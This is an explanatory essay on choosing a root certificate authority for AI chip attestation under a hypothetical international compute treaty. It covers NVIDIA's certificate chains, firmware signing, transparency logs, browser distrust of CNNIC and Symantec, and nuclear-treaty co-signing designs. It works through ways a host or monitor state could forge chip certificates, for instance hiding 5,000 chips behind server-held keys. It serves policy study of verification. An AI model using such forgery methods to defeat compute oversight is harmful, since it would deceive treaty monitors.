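# Who should be the root certificate authority for AI chips under an international treaty

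## How a chip proves its identity, and what the root signer controls

Modern AI chips can sign digital statements about themselves, and researchers have proposed that states use these statements to check one another's compliance with a treaty limiting AI development. No such treaty exists. Each statement depends on a root certificate authority, or root signer, whose signature a checker accepts without further proof. NVIDIA is the root signer for its own data-centre chips. Rival states would have to decide whether to accept NVIDIA in that role and, if not, who should replace it.

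Suppose two states have agreed not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, defines such a compute threshold as the quantity of computation above which a violation becomes possible. An agreement can set it as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) or as a processing speed (FLOP per second). A chip in a data centre in one state, the host, sends the other state, the monitor, a signed claim that a training run stayed under the limit. The monitor must decide whether to believe this claim, though it has never seen the chip and the host controls the network that carried the message.

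Public-key signatures give the monitor a reason to trust a chip's message. A signer holds two matched numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show who the holder is, though, because a host could generate a key pair on a laptop and use it to sign any message. So the monitor also needs a certificate, a document in which an issuer declares that a given public key belongs to a given genuine chip, and which the issuer signs with its own key. The issuer's key may need a certificate too, and the chain continues up to a root that the monitor decided in advance to trust.

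Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. *RFC 9334*, an architecture from the internet standards body IETF, divides the work among three roles. The attester, here the chip, produces evidence about itself. The verifier, or checker, appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. The monitor is the relying party, and it may run the verifier itself or leave that to someone else.

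Commercial chips already do this. According to the software company Red Hat (2026), NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips support attestation as part of confidential computing, a set of features that shields a customer's data from the owner of the machine, and the Rubin generation will too. The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items that each chip attests to. They include the hardware model, the driver version, whether debugging is on and whether the software matches its expected state, but nothing about what the chip has computed.

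A statement about a training run would need more than proof of a chip's identity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND, outlines how trusted system software could check the code, models and data of each workload and have the chips sign a certificate of how they produced their results. A limited version exists as open-source code. The training runs at issue occupy thousands of chips for months. Each chip could attest only to its own share of the work, so the monitor would have to add up the shares and check that none was missing.

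### The certificate chain of an NVIDIA H100

The H100 is a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the type of chip used for much AI training. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University intercepted functions in NVIDIA's driver and attestation software and extracted the five certificates used to prove the chip's identity (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026).

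| Certificate | What it identifies | Signing key | Where the checker gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's top authority | The root key itself | The checker's own stored copy |
| Model | The authority for a GPU model | The root key | NVIDIA's driver |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual chips | The model authority's key | NVIDIA's driver |
| Device identity | One physical GPU | The provisioner's key | The GPU |
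| Attestation | The key that signs the GPU's reports | The GPU's identity key | The GPU |

The root certificate is signed with the key it describes, so it proves nothing by itself. Its authority comes from the checker's decision to store it. The model and provisioner layers beneath it let a company keep its root key locked away and rarely use it, relying on subordinate keys for routine signing. NVIDIA (2026) describes a similar layout for the switch trays that connect its GPUs. An internal service stores and manages the root, the company keeps the second-level authority at its headquarters, and third-level authorities for the manufacturing facilities certify the devices directly. A monitor that accepts such a root also accepts every factory authority beneath it.

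The fourth level of the chain is the device identity certificate, whose private key is stored in the chip's fuses, tiny elements that the manufacturer can set only once. Nertney (2023) writes in NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that the company keeps the public key and destroys all its copies of the private key during manufacturing.

The GPU makes the last link itself. At each full reset, it derives an attestation key pair from its fused secret and measurements of certain firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs the chip. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip therefore derives the same key pair every time unless the measured firmware changes. The identity key signs the attestation certificate, and the attestation key signs the reports.

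To verify the chain, the checker collects the two lower certificates from the GPU and the upper three from the driver. It replaces the driver's root certificate with its own stored copy, because anyone who controls the driver could supply a false root and a false chain beneath it. It then checks each signature with the public key from the certificate above, starting at the device identity certificate and ending at the stored root. It also queries an NVIDIA server to find out whether the company has revoked (withdrawn) any certificate in the chain.

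The checker then examines the report. The request it sent to the GPU included a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits that the GPU must include in what it signs, so that the host cannot replay an old answer. The report that Gu and colleagues describe holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The checker tests the signature with the public key in the attestation certificate and compares the hashes with reference values, which it downloads from another NVIDIA service. The files containing these values have their own certificate chain, which ends in a separate root.

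Choosing a root signer for a treaty means deciding which root certificate the monitor loads into its checker and who holds the matching private key. Any government can already load one of NVIDIA's roots. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* offers the root for a newer switch platform to download, with a fingerprint for checking the copy. But the mathematics doesn't require the root to belong to the manufacturer. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, allows a single device to have identity certificates under several roots at once, each for a different checker. NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network card has spare slots where customers can install their own certificate chains, as NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains, but the separate security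 controllers that the company calls external roots of trust support only NVIDIA's certificates.

### Three powers that one company now holds

NVIDIA certifies its GPUs, authorises their firmware and runs a service that checks their attestations. A treaty could assign these three powers to different parties, but they are easy to mistake for one because a single company holds them all.

Whoever holds the root key decides, directly or through subordinate authorities, which public keys count as belonging to genuine chips. The root key doesn't let its holder see workloads or change what a chip does, and it isn't used to sign individual reports. But a dishonest holder could certify a key that isn't in any chip.

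A separate key, the firmware-signing key, authorises the low-level software that a chip will run. According to Nertney, NVIDIA writes and signs all firmware and microcode for the H100, and the chip verifies the signature before running any of it. The chip's report to a monitor passes through this firmware. Baker and colleagues warn that under secure boot, the feature that restricts a chip to approved system software, firmware attests to itself, so malicious firmware might hide that it is malicious. The reference values do not solve this problem. If one company signs both the firmware and the list of acceptable hashes, a match shows only that the chip is running what the company approved, and the monitor still has to trust the company. A monitor that controlled the root key but left firmware signing to a chipmaker under the host's influence could therefore receive a false report with valid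 certificates. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to transfer approval of firmware from an untrusted vendor to the monitor.

The checking service is the easiest of these powers to move. NVIDIA runs a cloud service that appraises a GPU's evidence and issues a signed token with the result. A party that reads only the token is trusting NVIDIA's verdict without examining the certificates itself. The service also collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, which a host might not want a foreign company to keep. Intel's Trust Authority service normally forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA, but Intel offers a local verifier as an alternative. A monitor could check evidence locally too, though it would still be trusting NVIDIA as long as it relied on NVIDIA's root certificate and reference values. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*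 (2026) similarly describes NVIDIA's attestation mechanisms in general as strong but dependent on trust in the vendor's hierarchy of keys.

### What a root signature leaves unproved

If every signature in the chain is valid, the monitor knows that an authority under the trusted root issued a certificate for the key, but not whether the chip has been altered since it left the factory. NVIDIA built these features for customers who rent machines and do not fully trust the owner, and Nertney lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, which they consider technically hard and likely to ruin the silicon. That difficulty is reasonable reassurance for a bank renting GPUs from a cloud company, but a host state would have the chips in its possession, could ruin many of them while practising,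 and would have a strong motive to succeed.

A chip can be genuine and have a valid certificate even if its designer has built in a backdoor. Baker and colleagues note that a monitor that distrusts the designer must confirm both that the manufactured chip matches the disclosed design and that the disclosed design contains no backdoor. For the first check, they propose taking a random sample of chips, stripping them layer by layer and scanning each layer with an electron microscope. Outsiders currently know far less about the chips than these checks would establish. Gu and colleagues had eight H100s to experiment on but still could not determine from public sources which of two security processors on the chip handles attestation, since an NVIDIA talk names one and the company's patents name the other. They add that the answer makes no difference to security because both processors lie inside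 the boundary that the customer must trust anyway, but this is less reassuring for a monitor that does not want to trust everything inside that boundary.

A second copy of the key might also exist. NVIDIA describes a factory procedure for destroying the copies, but no signature from a chip can confirm that this happened, because a copied key produces equally valid signatures. A key stolen after manufacture would too. For chips that attest to their location, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names extraction of the private key as the main security issue, since other chips could then pose as the one being tracked. Hardware built to guard secrets has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues write that a graduate student broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module with a laptop in 2020, despite its high security certification. They also cite an Intel report that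 counts 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes to deal with tampering and theft by enclosing an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which checks and reports what the chip does. The paper calls this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. An attempt to tamper with the case would erase its secrets, including the private key that signs the reports. Many units could combine their reports into one claim, for instance that a model's training used less than an agreed total of FLOP, without disclosing the exact figure. The monitor would still need somebody to certify the units' keys.

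### Five candidate arrangements

Treaty parties could leave the root key with the chipmaker, which is how commercial attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs works now. They could use co-signing, in which each state signs every chip's certificate with its own key and the checker requires some or all of those signatures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a related idea, a training run that begins only after all required parties have signed, but those signatures would authorize a computation rather than certify a chip's identity. The parties could also split one root key into shares held in different capitals, so that a quorum of states, perhaps five out of seven, would have to cooperate to produce a single threshold signature. They could hand the root key to an international body. Or they could do without a common root and gather evidence from outside the chips. *Fingerprinting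 All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this by recording the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster.

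## Keeping the chipmaker as root signer

The simplest arrangement would leave each chipmaker, such as NVIDIA, in charge of the root certificate for its own chips. The monitor would load each company's root certificate into its checker. Chips already in data centres could use their existing certificates, and the parties would not need to agree on a new institution before verification began.

A strong argument for keeping the chipmaker as root signer is that checks could start sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that new chips with better security would take at least two years, partly because the parties would have to convince one another that the chips had no backdoor. For tamper-proof flexHEG units added to existing chips, it estimates one to two years of development and another year for mass production and retrofitting. A treaty might need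 such hardware no matter who holds the root, but the parties could use the existing roots to start checking identities and firmware in the meantime.

The chipmaker also knows which chips are genuine. During provisioning, the factory step in which a chip gets its secret key and certificate, the company sees which public key came from which chip. Another signer would have to copy the company's list of keys or put its own people in the factory. If it copied the list, any false entry would carry over into the new certificates.

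NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in not forging certificates. Customers pay for confidential computing because they believe its certificates, and a forgery scandal would give them a reason to stop. In its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA makes a similar argument, warning that building backdoors into chips would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". The American memory-chip maker Micron shows how large the penalty for lost trust can be. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), China's internet regulator failed Micron in a security review in May 2023. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products, and companies outside the ruling's scope became wary of buying them.

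The prospect of losing sales deters a company less when it has few to lose. By early December 2026 the US Congress was close to barring NVIDIA from selling its better chips to China, which would leave China with less business to withdraw. A government that ordered a forgery could also compensate the company or give it no choice. The deterrent would then depend on customers in other countries, who would have to learn of the forgery and object to it even though it was aimed at someone else. They might well object, since the same company certifies their chips.

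### Who could deceive whom

A root is on the host's or the monitor's side depending on whose government can direct the company that holds it. Whoever directs the company could use the root to fake either compliance or a violation by the host. The table below is based on what a root key can do, not on actual incidents.

| | False proof of compliance | False proof of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Root on the host's side | The host can certify keys held outside any real chip and use them to report permitted work. The monitor is exposed. | The host could do this, but it would incriminate itself. |
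| Root on the monitor's side | The monitor could do this, but it would deceive itself. | The monitor can certify a key of its own and use it to report a forbidden run in the host's name. The host is exposed. |

Suppose a host has declared 100,000 chips and wants to use 5,000 of them for a secret training run. Its chipmaker generates 5,000 key pairs on an ordinary server and signs a device certificate for each, with plausible serial numbers. When the monitor sends random challenges, the server signs 5,000 reports that the chips are idle and running approved firmware, copying the firmware hashes from the published reference values. Every signature is valid and every response is fresh, while the 5,000 real chips work elsewhere and never answer a challenge. The chipmaker needs only one factory authority's key to do this. The monitor might notice the hidden chips' power consumption, but it would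 find nothing wrong with the certificates.

If the chipmaker that holds the root is on the monitor's side, the monitor could frame the host. It would have the chipmaker certify a key kept in an office rather than in a chip, use the key to sign a report of a training run above the limit, and show the report to the other treaty parties as though it had come from the host's data centre. If the certificate carries the serial number of a chip that the host has declared, the host can produce the chip and let neutral inspectors check that it holds a different key. If the serial number is new, the host can only deny ever having had the chip, which a guilty host would also do.

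How much the monitor would gain from forging a signed report depends on whether it needs to persuade third parties. In a treaty between two states, a government that wants to accuse the other or withdraw can do so without forging anything. In a treaty with many members, or one that sends disputes to arbitration, a signed report could persuade states that would otherwise stay neutral.

The monitor could also have the chipmaker withhold certificates from the host's new chips or revoke those already issued. The chips would then fail every check even though the host had done nothing wrong. If the treaty required states to switch off chips they could not verify, this would shut down part of a rival's computing capacity. Baker and colleagues value revocation because it prevents a stolen key from becoming a permanent weakness, but whoever controls it can also disqualify genuine chips.

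The United States and China have the most at stake, but they are not equally exposed. When the United States monitors NVIDIA chips in China, the root is on the monitor's side, so China risks false accusations and refused certificates. When China monitors NVIDIA chips in the United States, the root is on the host's side, so China risks accepting false proof of compliance. The United States would face that same risk when monitoring Huawei chips in China, if Huawei certified its own chips as NVIDIA does. Because NVIDIA's root would expose China in both countries, Chinese negotiators would have good reason to reject any description of it as neutral commercial infrastructure.

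### Grounds for suspicion

A government would need a company's cooperation to commit these abuses. Governments have wide powers over the firms in their territory, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is an unusually open example. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of American AI chips to China (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee considered in March 2026. Under that text, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad within a year of the bill's enactment, so that officials could check whether anyone had diverted them. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits.

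The toughest option would have each chip signal its location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's staff were more confident in private. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this," though they never put anything in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

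By 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law but had not yet been enacted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by voice vote on 26 March (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed it as one of three chip bills due to join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), and the full text was due within days. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

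The Chip Security Act would require NVIDIA to help the US government monitor the company's own customers. It would not require NVIDIA to issue a false certificate, though an order to do so would probably be secret. A location signal is of little use unless the chip signs it, so the same keys could end up serving both US export enforcement and a treaty with China. A Chinese official who resented the keys' use in export enforcement would find it hard to trust them for the treaty.

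China's government has already objected to the idea of tracking. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that had failed Micron, summoned NVIDIA to explain what it called vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA sold in China. The regulator's statement, translated by Geopolitechs, describes no particular flaw. As evidence, it cites American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American AI experts' claim that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Fortune (2025) also reported the regulator's concern about remote shutdown. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

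A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and this one came during trade talks, so the regulator may not have been acting on technical concerns alone. A root key by itself also doesn't let anyone track a chip or turn it off. Still, a regulator that doubts NVIDIA's word about hidden functions has little reason to trust its word about which keys are in real chips. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips that China can control.

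A better reason for doubt is that the US National Security Agency (NSA) put a backdoor into Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Devices make secret keys from random numbers, so an agency that can predict the numbers can work out the keys. If a chip factory used such a generator, the agency could hold the private keys of genuine chips with genuine certificates, without forging anything.

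The episode also fed suspicion of the elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000, which many digital signatures depend on. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA supplied a "seed" number for each curve with no explanation. A hash of the seed fixed part of the curve's formula, so if the agency had secretly known of a class of weak curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) describes a 2017 argument by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange that 2⁷⁰ possible seeds would have been enough to target a hypothetical class of 2⁶¹ weak curves.

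In October 2026 a team at the AI company Anthropic, using its model Claude, found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda, who had offered a prize for the answer, rewrote the procedure and confirmed the result. He then calculated how many curves a dishonest NSA could have chosen from using this procedure. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶ starting points. He assumed the agency could choose among the first 16 usable curves from each, which gives about 2³⁰ choices, a trillion times fewer than the suspected technique needed. About half of the valid seeds never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows why, but the allowance of 16 curves per starting point accounts for this.

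The NSA seems to have been innocent in this case, but it remained under suspicion for 26 years because nobody had kept a record of what it did. The NSA employee who was said to have made the seeds remembered hashing a joke about a pay rise, but his memory was wrong. Valsorda says that practitioners had no serious concerns even before the discovery, but that the theories appealed to the non-specialist public. Many of the officials deciding whether to accept a rival's root would also be non-specialists. They would face a harder question than the one about the curves, whose answer anyone could recompute, because no calculation can show that a chipmaker never kept a copy of a key.

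### Publishing every certificate

A transparency log, a public record of every certificate issued, would make it harder for a chipmaker to certify a false key in secret. Websites already have one, called Certificate Transparency. Google developed it after attackers or careless authorities produced false certificates for prominent sites, including Google's own, according to the survey *SoK: Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019).

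An authority submits each new certificate to a log server. The server hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value represents the whole list. If the operator later deletes or alters an entry, the value changes, so anyone who saved the old one can detect the change. The server also returns a signed timestamp, which commits the operator to adding the entry within a fixed period. Chrome requires these timestamps for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. A dishonest authority might collude with a log's operator, so browsers require timestamps from several logs, according to *SoK: Log Based Transparency Enhancing Technologies* (2023).

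A treaty could copy this by having the monitor's checker refuse any device certificate that lacks timestamps from two logs, one run by each side. The chipmaker could still certify false keys, but the rival government would see those certificates in its own log.

If the chipmaker certified all 100,000 of the host's declared chips and then added 5,000 false keys, the logs would hold 105,000 certificates for that host, and the monitor would ask about the surplus. There might be an innocent explanation, since some chips fail after certification and a company may certify replacements in advance. Website logs contain similar surpluses. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) points out that not every logged certificate is in use, and that the internet company Cloudflare obtains a backup for each customer in case a key is compromised. To keep the host from passing off forgeries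 as spares, the treaty would need a procedure for retiring certificates, perhaps with inspectors present when the host destroyed a broken chip.

A more careful host would leave no surplus. Its chipmaker could build 100,000 chips, certify 95,000 of them and issue the other 5,000 certificates to keys on a server. The logs would then show 100,000 certificates for 100,000 declared chips, while 5,000 uncertified chips were free for the secret run. Only a visit would expose this. If inspectors picked 60 certificates at random and asked to see the chip behind each, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one certificate without a chip. The host could not tailor the list of certificates to the visit, because the logs would fix it before the inspectors chose.

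A log of issued certificates cannot reveal a copied key, because the chip and the copy share one certificate. It also cannot reveal malicious firmware or a key from a rigged random number generator. The parties could log every approved version of the firmware, but that would only identify the code for the monitor to examine. The certificate log also does not list certificates that a chipmaker refused to issue.

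Transparency logs would protect a host from being framed much better than they would protect a monitor from false compliance. Website logs depend on somebody watching them. A domain's owner can spot a false certificate because it knows which ones it has requested, and it has good reason to look. If the root signer for chips sides with the monitor, the host is in the same position. If each entry had to name the country receiving the chip, the host could dispute an unfamiliar entry as soon as it appeared, perhaps months before anybody used the key to accuse it. If the root signer sides with the host, the host is the one cheating and will not complain, and the monitor cannot tell from a list of 100,000 entries which ones are false.

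States might also object to publishing how many chips they have. *SoK: Log Based Transparency Enhancing Technologies* reports that outsiders can mine the public logs of website certificates for business relationships and unreleased products. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) extends the logging system to support website names that their owners want to keep private. A treaty could restrict its logs to the parties, but each party would still have to show its rival how many certified chips it has.

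### What happened to CNNIC and Symantec

Browser makers have for years decided whether to trust roots owned by companies and states, and they have twice withdrawn trust from a large one. Those two cases are the best available evidence on whether outsiders can detect and punish abuse of a root.

The first concerned the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), whose roots nearly every browser accepted. CNNIC was a non-profit organisation under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that summoned NVIDIA ten years later. It gave MCS, an Egyptian company, a certificate that allowed MCS to issue certificates for any website, and relied on a contract to limit MCS to its own domains. MCS put the key into a firewall that intercepted its users' encrypted traffic, and the firewall issued false certificates for Google's sites.

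Google learned of the false certificates on 20 March 2015. Langley (2015), in *Maintaining digital certificate security*, explains that Chrome would have rejected them anyway, because Google had built the correct keys for its own sites into the browser. He thought false certificates for other sites probably existed, and sites whose keys were not built in would not have had this protection. Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015) concludes that an official audit might well have missed the certificate. It was valid for only 23 days, all outside an audit period, and the rules required a quarterly check of just one certificate or 3% of those issued.

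Google could recognise a false certificate because it knew its own keys. A monitor does not know which keys belong to a rival's chips, so it could build the right ones into its checker only if it had recorded them itself from chips it had examined. A treaty could arrange for the monitor to record keys when chips are delivered, but the monitor would then be doing much of a root signer's work.

On 1 April, Google announced that its products would stop recognising CNNIC's roots, though Chrome would accept existing certificates on a public list for a limited time. CNNIC would have to log all its certificates before Google would readmit it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, refused only certificates dated 1 April 2015 or later. It acknowledged that this relied on CNNIC to date its certificates honestly, so it asked CNNIC for a list of all valid certificates and reserved the right to act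 if an unlisted one turned up with an earlier date. CNNIC called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible" in its *Declaration* (2015).

Mozilla had treated earlier offenders more gently. The American company Trustwave had knowingly sold a customer certificates for intercepting traffic, and Mozilla blocked the certificates but took no action against the company. When a certificate from the French government's authority, ANSSI, ended up in a firewall, Mozilla limited ANSSI's roots to websites under the domains of France and its territories. Mozilla gave reasons for treating CNNIC more harshly, including that CNNIC had broken its own written policy and had given an outside organisation the power to issue certificates without vetting it. Mozilla had also warned all authorities after the Trustwave case that it would act. These reasons are fair, but a government whose root had been removed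 might notice only that the American company was still trusted. Under a treaty, the rival state itself would be the judge, so the suspicion of bias would be stronger.

Symantec was an American company with a large certificate business, and removing its roots took much longer. In January 2017 it emerged that Symantec had issued certificates that the domains' owners had not requested (Böck, 2017, *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*). Google proposed severe measures in March and, after considerable debate, settled on a plan at the end of July. *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) presents the delay as reasonable time for a transition to new infrastructure. In the first stages, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 65 rejected certificates from the old system issued after 1 December 2017, and Chrome 66 rejected those issued before June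 2016. Google had first wanted to reject the pre-June 2016 certificates in August 2017, but most users were not due to get Chrome 66 until 17 April 2018, 15 months after the discovery.

By September 2017 Symantec had sold the business to another authority, DigiCert, according to The SSL Store's *Official* (2017). This supports the claim that a scandal can make a root signer lose its market. But neither case shows that outsiders would catch a state that forged certificates on purpose. MCS carelessly impersonated Google on a network where Google could find out. A host would give its forged reports only to the monitor, and would design them to pass the monitor's checks.

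Browsers could also stop trusting these roots because websites could get certificates elsewhere. The owner of a site with a Symantec certificate could replace it with one from another authority. NVIDIA's chips would have no such alternative if NVIDIA were their only root signer. If China removed NVIDIA's root from its checker, it would lose its evidence about every NVIDIA chip in the United States, including those with genuine certificates. That would be close to suspending the treaty, so a monitor would hesitate to do it over a few hundred doubtful certificates.

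Mozilla's compromise would suit a treaty better. The monitor could keep accepting certificates it had seen before a certain date and refuse later ones until the dispute was over. It would not have to trust the chipmaker's dates if it used timestamps from a log on its own territory. The host could still prove things about its old chips but not about its new ones, so it would have a reason to settle. But the monitor would still be relying on old certificates from a signer it had caught cheating.

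### Accepting each other's companies

The United States and China could agree to accept root certificates from each other's chipmakers. China would load NVIDIA's root to check chips in the United States, and the United States would load Huawei's to check Huawei chips in China. Each root would be controlled by a company from the country being checked, so each country could fake its own compliance, but neither could use these chips to frame the other. The governments would not need a shared institution, and China could present the deal at home as equal treatment for its industry.

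But equal exposure would not make either side honest. The threat of forgery in return deters only a state that expects to be caught, and a monitor relying on certificates would have little chance of catching it. Each government might also reason that the other was probably cheating already and that it would fall behind if it didn't cheat too.

The exchange would be less equal than it looks if one country had more chips or faster ones, because hiding 5% of them would then conceal more computing power than the other country could hide the same way. Baker and colleagues add that a chip designer might misstate its hardware's performance. If a chip were faster than declared, a monitor that multiplied declared speed by hours of use would underestimate the computation. To rule this out, the United States would have to test Huawei's chips itself, and China would have to test NVIDIA's.

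The exchange doesn't cover NVIDIA chips in China, because NVIDIA's root is on the monitor's side. China could avoid this exposure by replacing them with Huawei chips, whose root is on China's side. The Ministry of State Security's advice on sensitive posts already supports such a switch, and a ban on Blackwell sales would push Chinese companies further toward Huawei. If China switched, the United States would lose its most reliable certificates there and have to depend on Huawei's.

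## Having each state sign every chip's certificate

If governments exchange roots, each still relies on a company that its rival can direct. Under co-signing, each could instead check for its own signature on the certificates of its rival's chips. American engineers developed the principle behind this for nuclear treaties, where they also needed readings they could trust from equipment on a rival's territory.

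### Sensors that neither side trusted

Gustavus Simmons, who headed cryptography at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, worked for years on seismic sensors that would detect banned nuclear tests. Each sensor would stand on the host's land and send its data to the monitor. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, assumes that both parties are deceitful. The monitor fears that the host will alter the data to hide a test, while the host fears that the monitor will forge evidence of a test or use the sensor to send home secrets.

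A device could leak secrets through its signatures. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a textbook by the security researcher Ross Anderson, describes an American proposal from the Carter years to move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would sign one bit showing whether the silo held a missile, so the Soviet Union could count the missiles without learning where they were. But some signature methods use a fresh random number each time. A sensor could try different numbers until the signature contained a chosen pattern, and ten hidden bits would be enough to identify a silo. Anderson's remedy is a signature method that involves no random choice, such as RSA. A host would want the same protection against AI chips supplied by the monitor's side, because the chips' signatures could otherwise carry details of the host's models.

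The host also wanted to read every message before it left the country. If the sensor and the monitor shared one secret key, the host could not have it in advance, because it could then forge messages. It would have to release each message on trust and wait for the key. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that public-key methods avoid this, because the host can hold the key that checks messages without holding the key that makes them. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a 1996 Sandia report, recommends public-key methods for treaties with many members.

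Someone still has to build the device that signs, and neither superpower would trust a device built by the other. *A New Family of Authentication Protocols* (Anderson, Bergadano and colleagues) describes a solution that the company TRW designed for the NSA in the 1970s, for sensors in missile silos under the SALT II arms treaty. A Russian device encrypted each message, and an American device then encrypted the result. Each side released its keys only after all the parties had logged the message, when no one could use the keys to forge it.

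Simmons's 1988 design also chains two or more separate authentication channels, so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. A host that wanted to hide a test would need the monitor's part of the chain to authenticate the false data, and a monitor that wanted to invent a test would need the host's part. Simmons claims four properties for the design:

- No party ever has to keep any of the data secret from another.
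- Nobody can make an undetectable forgery unless all the parties collude.
- No party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence in the data.
- The parties can convince an outside arbiter that the data are authentic.

These claims assume, as Simmons states at the start, that the sensor itself is sound and that the parties can cheat only by forging, altering or resending its data. This was reasonable for a seismometer. Anderson's chapter describes instruments sealed in a steel tube, in a drill hole backfilled with concrete, where they would probably detect any attempt to dig them out. One side could build several devices and let the other dismantle a sample to look for hidden functions. The device would generate its signing key only after both sides had sealed it. Otherwise a government could disown an embarrassing message by claiming that the official who made the key had defected and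 forged it.

An AI chip is much harder to vouch for than a seismometer, because its report passes through firmware that can falsify it. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) distinguishes whether monitoring equipment reports accurately from whether the data came from that equipment unaltered. Co-signing a chip's certificate helps establish only where the data came from.

A later American design, the Red Box, lets the host review data about nuclear warheads before a monitor sees them. The device, described in *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data Through the use of Secret and Public Cryptographic Keys* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014), collects data from several sensors, checks that each sensor is authentic, signs the data and passes them to the host. The host can remove secret parts and forward the rest, and the monitor can still confirm that the rest is genuine. One way to allow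 this is to sign a list of hashes, one for each piece of data, so that the monitor can check the remaining pieces when others are missing. *The Hash Box* (Hughes, Boydston and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem for photographs and other digital records from inspections. A host of AI chips could use this method to hide a model's name while showing how much computation the model had used.

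The Red Box uses one device to sign for all the sensors, so both parties have to be satisfied with that device. In Los Alamos National Laboratory slides on this kind of equipment, the host certifies it, the monitor authenticates it, and either can veto the design. The monitor may not supply "black boxes".

### One certificate or several

In Simmons's design, every reading passes through both parties' channels. If states instead co-signed chip certificates, they would vouch once that a key belongs to a genuine chip, and the chip would then sign all its reports alone. A host that later extracted the key could forge reports under certificates that both states had signed. A closer copy of Simmons's design would place two signing processors beside each chip, one from each state, and require both to sign every report. Each host would then have to accept a rival's processor in its data centres,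 which is much like the black box that the Los Alamos slides rule out.

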